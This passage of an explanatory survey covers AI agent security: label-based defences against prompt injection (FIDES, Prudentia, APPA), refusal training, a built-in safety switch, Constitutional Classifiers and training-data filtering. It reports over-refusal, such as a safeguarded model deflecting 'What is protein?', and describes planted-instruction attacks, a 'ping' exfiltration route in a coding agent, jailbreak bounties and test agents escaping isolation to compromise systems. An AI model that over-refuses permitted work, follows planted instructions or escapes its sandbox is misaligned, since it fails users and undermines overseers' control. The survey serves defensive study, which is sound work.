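The software fills in the summary only when it sends the e-mail. The planner has read only Ana's request and two variable names, so its context is still trusted and the program allows the call. The second model reads the stranger's instruction but cannot send anything. The programmer Simon Willison described this division of work in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. FIDES adds labels to this pattern, and hides a result from the planner only when showing it would make the context's labels stricter.

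In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on the content of the e-mails. For example, Ana might ask the planner to create a calendar event if any of her latest e-mails requests a meeting. The planner cannot choose its next step while the answer is in a variable, so it has the second model check for a meeting request. Constrained decoding enforces a schema that allows only "true" or "false", and the planner reads the result. If it is "true", the planner has the second model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

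The e-mails can contain any text, but the planner receives only "true" or "false", so every e-mail that produces "true" has the same effect on its next step. An answer chosen from *N* permitted values carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and about 1.6 bits for a choice of three tasks. A free-text answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 1,660 bits, which is enough for a planted instruction. FIDES can include the type of answer in the label, so that a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text.

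Accepting even one bit is an exception to the rule that untrusted data must not influence actions. A planted instruction could make the second model answer "true" when nobody had requested a meeting, and then supply false details for the event. It could not make the planner send money, because neither answer leads to a payment. Repeated questions weaken this limit. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, and enough answers could spell out an entire e-mail. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and capped the number of calls for this reason.

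### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues show that their label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take the tool calls from any run of the agent, and let *g* be their combined effect on the stored data. Now compare two versions of the data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that differ only in their secrets. The property requires that

if *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same public data, then so do *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂)

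Changing a secret must not change anything that the same calls write in public. A run that copied Ana's salary into a public post would violate this property, because a different salary would produce a different post. The property depends on correct labels and working software, not on the model's good behaviour.

The policy for sending e-mail deliberately departs from explicit secrecy. The manager was not a permitted reader of the stranger's e-mail, but the policy allowed the summary to be sent because the planner had requested it in a trusted context. The policy treats such a request as the user's own decision to share. A planner that misinterpreted Ana's instructions could therefore send her private mail to the wrong person.

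Explicit secrecy also doesn't prevent an observer from learning about secrets from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose an agent posts the word "Done" in one public channel if a salary is above a certain figure and in another if it is below. Neither post contains the salary, but anyone who knows the rule can tell whether it is above or below that figure. A stronger property called non-interference would rule this out. But once an agent had used a tool that might read secrets, enforcing non-interference would essentially bar it from using any tool that might write in public. Costa and colleagues considered that too restrictive.

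In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) also try to trace the less direct routes, including paraphrases, decisions, and memories that an agent keeps between sessions. On 400 test scenarios, their tool detected flows from sources to actions substantially better than a FIDES-style baseline. It works offline, so it audits an agent's actions but does not block them.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. FIDES infers an e-mail's readers from its addresses, but someone may have shared it more widely. A developer might also relabel a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no planted instructions in it, and the protection then depends on the classifier's accuracy.

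Finally, a permitted message can contain false or unwanted text. The stranger's e-mail could make the second model write an empty summary or add the sentence about winter from the biodiversity example, and the manager would receive the result. The benchmark that Costa and colleagues used includes a planted instruction to praise a particular place to the user, and FIDES is not designed to stop this kind of attack. The text keeps its untrusted label, which an application could show to the reader.

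### Results on AgentDojo

That benchmark, *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests, set in a simulated office suite, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. Its planted instructions appear where a stranger's text naturally might, such as in the body of an e-mail. A program then checks the simulated environment to see, for example, whether money has moved, so no language model has to judge the outcome (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

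Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic planner that reads every result directly, and with a planner that uses variables but can never look inside them. These are the numbers of attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o as the model:

| Planner | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

FIDES hides text in variables, but the planner can open a variable and read its contents. After that, protection depends on the policy check, which blocks tool calls that violate the policy.

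The counts exclude cases that the researchers rejected after inspecting them. AgentDojo's own program had counted three successes against FIDES with the checks on, but it sometimes counted calls that the policy had blocked or actions that the policy allowed, such as a Slack message that everyone in the channel was allowed to read. The zeros therefore mean that no attack achieved anything the policies forbade, though the planted text may still have had an effect.

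The zeros also nearly follow from the design. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field with the wrong label. In a real deployment, nobody would have a list of the attacks in advance. The rule for risky tools also checked the context in which the planner requested a call but not the labels of the arguments. If the planner paid a bill with an account number that the second model had extracted from an untrusted file, the payment would go through even if an attacker had changed the number. FIDES can check arguments too, but this blocks more tasks.

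To measure that price, Costa and colleagues counted how many ordinary tasks each planner completed when nobody was attacking it. These are simple averages over the four settings:

| Model and planner | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 84% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 61% | 50% |
| o1, basic | 84% | 44% |
| o1, FIDES | 78% | 61% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. With the checks off, handling variables lowered o1's completion rate by 6.3 points, but it lowered GPT-4o's by 23.7, largely because GPT-4o used the second model inconsistently. With o1, the total loss from adding security was 23 points, from 84% of tasks completed by an unprotected agent to 61% by a fully protected one.

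FIDES did better than the basic planner except on the travel tasks, where it completed 41% with GPT-4o and the basic planner completed 73%. Many travel tools needed no trusted context as long as no secrets leaked, so the basic planner could use them freely. The researchers left schema-limited answers out of the tests because they thought most AgentDojo tasks did not need them, so the one-bit method is untested here.

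### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data are. Sending a summary to the manager is data-independent because the planner can write all three calls before the inbox is opened. In a data-dependent task, the right calls depend on the data. A planner can still handle such a task with little risk if a few yes-or-no answers or a choice from a short list of options is enough to determine the calls.

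The policy can block legitimate tasks when the instructions have to come from untrusted text. A user may ask an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, or to read a letter from the landlord and do what it asks. Once the planner reads the file, its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the payment the user wanted. About 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks were data-dependent in this way, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Improving the model would not solve this, because the policy cannot distinguish a landlord's instruction from an attacker's when both have the same label.

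Hiding data can also let an agent complete a task without seeing relevant information. In one banking task, the user asked for a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner saw the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It judged a large payment suspicious without reading what it was for, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had reached the planner, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

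A person can approve a tool call that relies on untrusted data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that many real agents already ask the user before any consequential action, so it is unfair to compare FIDES working alone with an unprotected agent that would need constant approval. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent that asks before every consequential call finished 24.3% of the tasks this way, and FIDES finished 50.1%.

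The paper's own planner, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It runs on top of FIDES, and its prompt describes the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes the label to trusted. If an e-mail contains a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 interventions across the benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed a similar share of tasks. The risk is that an endorsement covers the entire e-mail, so a user who overlooks an eleventh item planted by someone else approves that too.

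On a second benchmark, WASP, hiding untrusted text improved ordinary performance as well. The tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post on imitation GitLab and Reddit sites. Planted text diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of the tests, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. With o3-mini on the Reddit site, Prudentia completed 58% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the basic agent, partly because the planted text often confused the basic agent. Prudentia needed no approvals, since neither task requires the planner to read what strangers have written.

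### Recovering from a blocked call

Labels only get stricter as an agent reads more, so after one untrusted web page, an agent may be unable to use its important tools for the rest of a session. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with temporary branches. The agent starts a copy of itself with the same labels, and the copy reads the web page. The copy can then return a few fields that the agent specified beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and the software discards everything else the copy has read or written. The fields can hold bounded numbers or choices from a fixed list, but no free text. As with the one-bit answer, the schema limits the form of what comes back, but a copy under an attacker's influence can still return a false severity level, so whoever deploys the system has to decide whether to trust the returned values.

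If a call fails its check, the software also identifies what could make the call allowed, such as a manager's approval for that one call. Kravchenko and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated multi-step office jobs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of its attempts, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions.

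For comparison, they set up two configurations of FIDES, which completed between 36% and 46% of attempts on the same jobs and allowed between 26% and 35% of attacks to succeed. Many of the jobs depended on rules that the FIDES policies in the test did not contain, such as rules about the exact recipient, the order of steps or actions that must happen only once. The result is therefore weak evidence about label tracking itself, but it shows how easily an agent with strict enforcement can remain open to attack because nobody has written the relevant rule.

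Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out because leading models now resist its fixed attacks even without a defence. An attacker can adapt to a trained model by looking for wording that fools it, but better wording gains little against a system like FIDES, where it is more useful to look for a missing rule, a wrong label or a software fault. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a case in the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. A planted instruction could make the agent read secret keys from a file and put them into the address it looked up. The paper also mentions agents in internal tests at OpenAI that escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

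### The work of writing labels and policies

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. An instruction planted in a report may cause the agent to open a file of passwords, but the file's contents are labelled "private", so the software blocks the agent from posting them in a public comment. The developer has to add the labels, and the software treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A forgotten label therefore removes the protection without warning. Kravchenko and colleagues' system instead records an unlabelled result as unknown, and blocks any sensitive call that depends on it unless an approved procedure can determine the label.

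Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes for GitHub's command-line agent and for the server through which agents use GitHub. The server labels files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. This saves work, but the server would also label a planted instruction as trusted if someone had copied it into a private repository. To fully connect another server, a developer must write a schema for each tool's output, a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and a policy for the tool. Many tools already have general descriptions, such as "read-only", that can serve as a rougher substitute.

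This labour may explain why few products used the method before. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, a month before Microsoft's release. Fifteen asked users to approve actions and 14 let them write policies, but none let them label data as trusted or untrusted. The researchers believe such labels fit poorly with how people think about their data. Many of the policies were plain-English instructions to the agent, which are easy to write but rely on the model to follow them, so a planted instruction can override them.

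Several groups have had language models draft the formal rules. In one earlier system that Wang and colleagues cite, the model produced 71% of the necessary rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a model to translate prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into a formal policy language, and a separate step to criticise the drafts. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules. *Environment Steering* (2026) also generates a policy for each task. The drafts were checked by hand, but the paper acknowledges that some policies may be too strict and others too loose. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a model to propose labels, which a person then verifies.

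This kind of system thus also relies on a trained model's judgement, as did the robot shield whose constraints a language model wrote, but at an earlier stage, when there is time to inspect the model's work. In *ActGov* (2026), for example, a model proposes new rules after an attack has succeeded or a harmless task has failed. A program then proves that the revised set still satisfies certain fixed requirements, and an administrator reviews it before it takes effect. The proof cannot show that the requirements themselves express what the users and administrators wanted, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open research problem.

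## Harmful requests: trained refusals, a built-in safety switch and separate classifiers

Labels and policies can stop an agent from sending a file to a stranger, but they can't help judge whether an answer to a chemistry question would help someone make a poison. No grammar describes the rule "do not help people do serious harm", because a nurse and a murderer can use the same facts. But people can recognise many clear cases, so developers can collect examples for training. They can train the model itself to refuse, train a switch inside the model that selects between answering and refusing, or train separate classifiers and have ordinary software act on the results.

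### How models learn to refuse

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests using standard fine-tuning methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with refusals. In preference training, they rank a refusal above a helpful answer if the request is harmful, and below it if the request is harmless. A variant called constitutional AI reduces the need for human labels by having a language model criticise answers against written principles. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of RealSafe-R1-7B, whose safety training used only about 15,000 examples, a third of them jailbreaks. Such training changes what a model tends to write. Methods that aim to remove what it knows are a separate approach.

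Two findings from 2024 suggested that safety training changes a model in a fairly simple way. Xiangyu Qi and others reported that it alters the model's probabilities mostly over the first few tokens of a response. A response that begins "I can't help with that" will nearly always go on to refuse, so training gains little from changing the later tokens. Andy Arditi and others studied the lists of numbers that a network computes at each position in the text. A direction is a fixed pattern in such a list, and a weighted sum of the numbers measures how strongly the pattern is present. As Zong and colleagues recount, a single direction largely controlled refusal in each model that Arditi's group studied. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Later work by Tom Wollschläger and others found several such directions instead of one.

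### Where refusals sit in the weights

Zong and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for refusals. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position in the text separately. The researchers took two pairs of models, each with a safety-trained model and a matching one without that training. In each pair, they copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They used only requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the other had answered.

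These are the results for RealSafe-R1-7B, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0:

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |
| Attention and MLP, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLP, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
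| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |

The MLP weights mattered more than the attention weights. In smaller tests on both pairs of models, copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. This may be partly because MLPs hold most of the weights in models of this kind. The two hybrids between them refused at most 69 of the 100 requests, so at least 31 refusals needed more than either part alone supplied.

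The evidence for a particular location within the MLPs is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided them into blocks of four layers and searched for the best combination by adding one block at a time. Layers 8–11 came first in all six of the smaller tests. In two of these, however, that block only tied with others on refusals, and a secondary count of other safe answers settled the tie. In one of those two, no single block produced any refusals. On the larger set of 100 requests, layers 8–11 led to 13 refusals and layers 20–23 to 11. Most of the effect came from combining blocks. Six of the seven blocks together produced 64 refusals, but adding the seventh reduced this to 61.

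### What refusals cost, and how later training changes them

With all the MLP weights copied, the model also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, a problem researchers call over-refusal. The rate for ordinary questions may differ, because the researchers selected these harmless requests in a similar way to the harmful ones. The result does show that wanted and unwanted refusals partly depend on the same weights. The two can still be separated to some extent, since copying the second half of the layers restored 44 proper refusals with only seven false ones.

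Even a low rate of over-refusal affects many people, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would correctly refuse 99 and wrongly refuse 9,999. Many of the wrongly refused requests would come from people whose work resembles the forbidden activity, such as toxicologists and security engineers.

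Refusals can also change when someone trains the model further for another purpose. The new training adjusts the same weights, and if its examples contain no refusals, nothing in its objective preserves them. Zong and colleagues cite two 2023 papers showing that a little later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. One of the papers found that this happens even when users do not intend it. Zong and colleagues suggest that the concentration of safeguards in a few MLP blocks could explain this fragility. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it because they copied weights and did not fine-tune the hybrids.

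Fine-tuning can strengthen some refusals while weakening others. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 9,000 everyday instructions with helpful answers, as a baseline for their own design. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, the model then refused 55% of the harmful prompts, up from 42%, and answered 84.8% of the harmless ones, down from 94.8%. On another benchmark, CatQA, the success rate of direct harmful questions fell from 34.9% to 18.7%, but that of one kind of disguised prompt rose from 11.1% to 36.4%. A developer who fine-tunes a model for customer service therefore has to test its refusals again, using more than one kind of prompt.

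### A switch inside the model

Feng and colleagues wanted a refusal decision that people could read and set. Halfway through the layers of the same small model, they inserted a module that processes the whole prompt and computes a score *z*. The score determines a single bit, *s*:

*s* = 1 if *z* > 0, and *s* = 0 otherwise

A value of 1 means "safe, so answer" and 0 means "unsafe, so refuse". The upper layers, which produce the response, receive this bit and some others. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also set *s* by hand.

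The researchers trained the design in two stages. They first froze the original model and trained the new module as a classifier on 36,000 prompts, half everyday instructions and half requests that had led other models to give unsafe answers. They then froze the classifier and trained the upper layers on 9,000 harmless prompts. Each prompt appeared twice, once with *s* = 1 and a helpful answer, and once with *s* = 0 and one of twelve stock refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill this request." Because the prompt was the same both times, the model could learn which response to give only from *s*.

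The second stage worked very well, as the XSTest results show:

| | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| *s* set to 1 by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| *s* set to 0 by hand | 0% | 100% |
| *s* computed from the prompt | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The last row is the relevant one for a deployed system. The model with the switch refused 115 more harmful prompts and 155 more harmless ones than the original model. It refused to answer "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about closing a computer program. XSTest deliberately uses harmless prompts with alarming words, so the false refusal rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, but the study does not measure that.

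Feng and colleagues report attack success rates of 0% to 0.7% on two of their three attack benchmarks. On the third, AdversarialQA, the rate was below 4% for three styles of prompt but between 18.6% and 20.4% for the fourth, compared with only 5.8% for the ordinary fine-tuned baseline. The average over all the tests was about 2%, compared with 24% for the original model and 17% for the baseline. All the attacks came from fixed sets, and the score counts only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%. The design also reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 36.1% to 24.0%, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of mathematics in their training data. They tested only one model, which has about a billion weights.

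The slot for the bit is part of the architecture, so every prompt gets a value of *s* and the upper layers always receive it. Training determines which value a prompt gets. On new prompts from the same two sources as the training data, the module separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly, with average scores of about 17 and −14. Its poor results on XSTest suggest that it had learned the easier task of telling everyday instructions from alarming ones, rather than harmless requests from harmful ones.

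Training also determines what the upper layers do with the bit. They still produce each token through softmax, so the model's refusal of all 450 prompts when *s* was 0 shows a very strong tendency but not a hard constraint. The module also doesn't stop the harmful request from reaching the upper layers. Software draws the other bits at random when the model is in use, so the prompt's meaning must pass through the ordinary output of the lower layers, whatever the value of *s*. A designer could make refusal certain by having software return a stock sentence whenever *s* is 0, much as Xu and colleagues' system does when its guard model rates a request as high risk. Users would hardly notice the difference, since the model learned its refusals from stock sentences.

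### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers leave enforcement to software. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and software creates more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques. The researchers then fine-tune language models on the results to act as classifiers. To cover a new danger, developers can extend the constitution and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

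One classifier screens the user's prompt. After each token the main model writes, another classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the response. The stop is as strict as any hard constraint, but whether it happens depends on what the classifier has learned.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. One seemed to at first, but a software fault had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the response. The fixed software in such a system therefore needs testing as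 well as the trained part.

This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. Its value was as a test of how much protection classifiers could add to trained refusals. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the participants' prompts on several versions of the system:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
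| Trained refusals | about 14% |
| Trained refusals and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusals and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Trained refusals made little difference here, partly because participants had often reworded the questions until they seemed innocent. The rewording also explains why so few attacks succeeded against the model with no safety training. In a separate test, the researchers used jailbreaks they had already found to work on an unguarded model. These succeeded 86% of the time with trained refusals alone and less than 5% of the time with an improved set of classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

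### Making the classifiers cheaper

Some attacks got past this design by making the request and the response each look harmless when read alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because flagged exchanges went on to the second stage instead of being refused immediately.

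In their final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the main model has already computed while writing:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of the model's internal numbers at the current token, *w* is a learned list of the same length, *b* is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe measures a direction inside the model, as Arditi's group did for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would take about 8 billion operations.

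Training a probe to work in the middle of a response is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph. The researchers instead weighted the error at each token by exp(*z*), where *z* is the probe's score before σ, and divided by the total so that the weights summed to 1. If the scores at three tokens are −4, −3 and 5, the third token gets more than 99.9% of the weight. A low score on the harmless opening of a dangerous response then adds very little to the error, while a single confident false alarm in a harmless response adds a lot. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not set off an alarm.

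When the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier also examines it, and the software takes a weighted average of the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than two separate classifiers did.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
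|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well established, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last row is based on a single serious vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. If the final system had been no better than the first, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. More encouragingly, in about 1,700 hours, no tester found a method that got the system to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

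Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. But their version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the drop seems to come from different thresholds and other changes in the set-up, not from the new techniques. These percentages include correct refusals, so the share of queries refused by mistake is lower still. The classifiers refuse one query in 2,000, far less often than the built-in switch did on XSTest, although the prompts in the two tests are too different for a direct comparison.

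### One model with two sets of safeguards

Separate classifiers let a company offer the same model to different customers under different rules. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, whose safeguards are less strict.

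According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing programs that exploit a software flaw. They also block penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and find weaknesses, and most biology research tasks. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). The safeguards also check for patterns of misuse across several requests.

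Passing the request to an older fallback model makes a false alarm less harmful, since the user still gets an answer. It also makes protection depend partly on the older model's own refusals. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests of the previous version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

The classifiers produced many false alarms at first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published at the June launch, acknowledged that the company had set them cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues measured, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is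 the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter asked "What is protein?" and got a response from the weaker model.

Anthropic has loosened the safeguards since then. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). With Fable 5.2 in November, blocks fell about 55% from Fable 5.1's level, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before (quoted in Help Net Security).

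The two products have identical weights, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of trained refusals this way, because a version of the model without them has different weights.

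The arrangement works only while Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the classifiers. The trained refusals would remain because they are part of the weights, though later fine-tuning can weaken them.

### A proof about a toxicity score

A classifier's score is a number, so mathematicians can prove properties of it. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, 2025) proposes a filter that would keep a language model's toxicity score below a chosen limit. The filter uses a control barrier function, a tool engineers use to keep machines such as robots within safe limits.

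Let *c* be the score that a toxicity classifier gives to the text so far plus the token the model is about to produce. Let *L* be the limit, and let *m* = *L* − *c* be the safety margin. The filter has to keep *m* from falling below zero as the calculation passes through the layers. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

rate of change of *m* ≥ −*k* × *m*

where *k* is a positive constant. If the limit is 0.5, the score is 0.3 and *k* is 1, the score may rise at a rate of at most 0.2. At a score of 0.49, it may rise at a rate of only 0.01. A margin that starts at *m*₀ can therefore shrink no faster than *m*₀ × exp(−*kt*), which never reaches zero.

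To meet the condition, Silvestre and colleagues add a controller that steers the first token's internal numbers at every layer. The first token influences the last one through attention, and the last one determines what the model writes next. Steering immediately changes only how fast the last token's numbers move, not the numbers themselves, so they use a second-order version of the condition. They prove that for almost every choice of the model's weights, the controller can always make an adjustment that keeps the score within the limit.

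The proof treats the layers as one continuous process, although a real model has a few dozen separate steps. It also requires a classifier whose score varies smoothly and does not go flat near the limit, a controller that can move the first token freely, and a safe starting state. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of the controller to others and report no experiments, so the filter is a theoretical result for now.

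Even a perfect implementation would guarantee only that a text's toxicity score stays within the limit. The proof works for any function that meets the smoothness conditions, including one that measures how formal a text is. If people label the training examples badly, or if the examples lack a certain kind of threat, the classifier's scores may be wrong, and the filter will enforce them just as exactly. A veiled threat that scores 0.1 would pass under a limit of 0.5 without contradicting the theorem.

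## Hazardous knowledge: leaving it out compared with training a model to withhold it

A model may fail to explain how to make a virus more infectious because its weights don't contain the answer, or because training or a classifier prevents it from giving the answer. A user who gets no answer can't tell which. The difference matters most when a company publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can get round both classifiers and trained refusals. The company can't recall the copies, so the only safeguard left is the absence of hazardous knowledge from the weights.

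Developers can keep hazardous text out of the training data, or confine what the model learns from it to certain weights and then delete those weights. In unlearning, they instead fine-tune a finished model to suppress hazardous knowledge it has learned.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

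Their filter had two stages. The first searched the training data for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The second stage used a small classifier to score the rest and discarded any document that scored above 0.0105. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping hazardous text. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the term search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

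To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing would score about 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they made two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives.

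| Filter (main stage, final stage) | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word search, word search | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word search, both stages of the filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages of the filter throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

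The filtered models did no better than guessing when they rated each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, they still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because pruning the questions did not remove every shortcut. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. The higher average in the third row comes almost entirely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

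The unfiltered model also learned little hazardous biology, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it scored above 50% on the original test. A larger model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses.

### What further training brings back

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with an unlearning method called Circuit Breaking, which trains a small set of added weights to keep the model's internal numbers the same on harmless text and make them unrelated to the original ones on hazardous text. The two methods worked about equally well on direct questions. Circuit Breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice test, and filtering did slightly better when the models rated each answer separately.

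The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. WikiText had not taught the Circuit Breaking model the hazardous biology, so that knowledge must have been in its weights all along.

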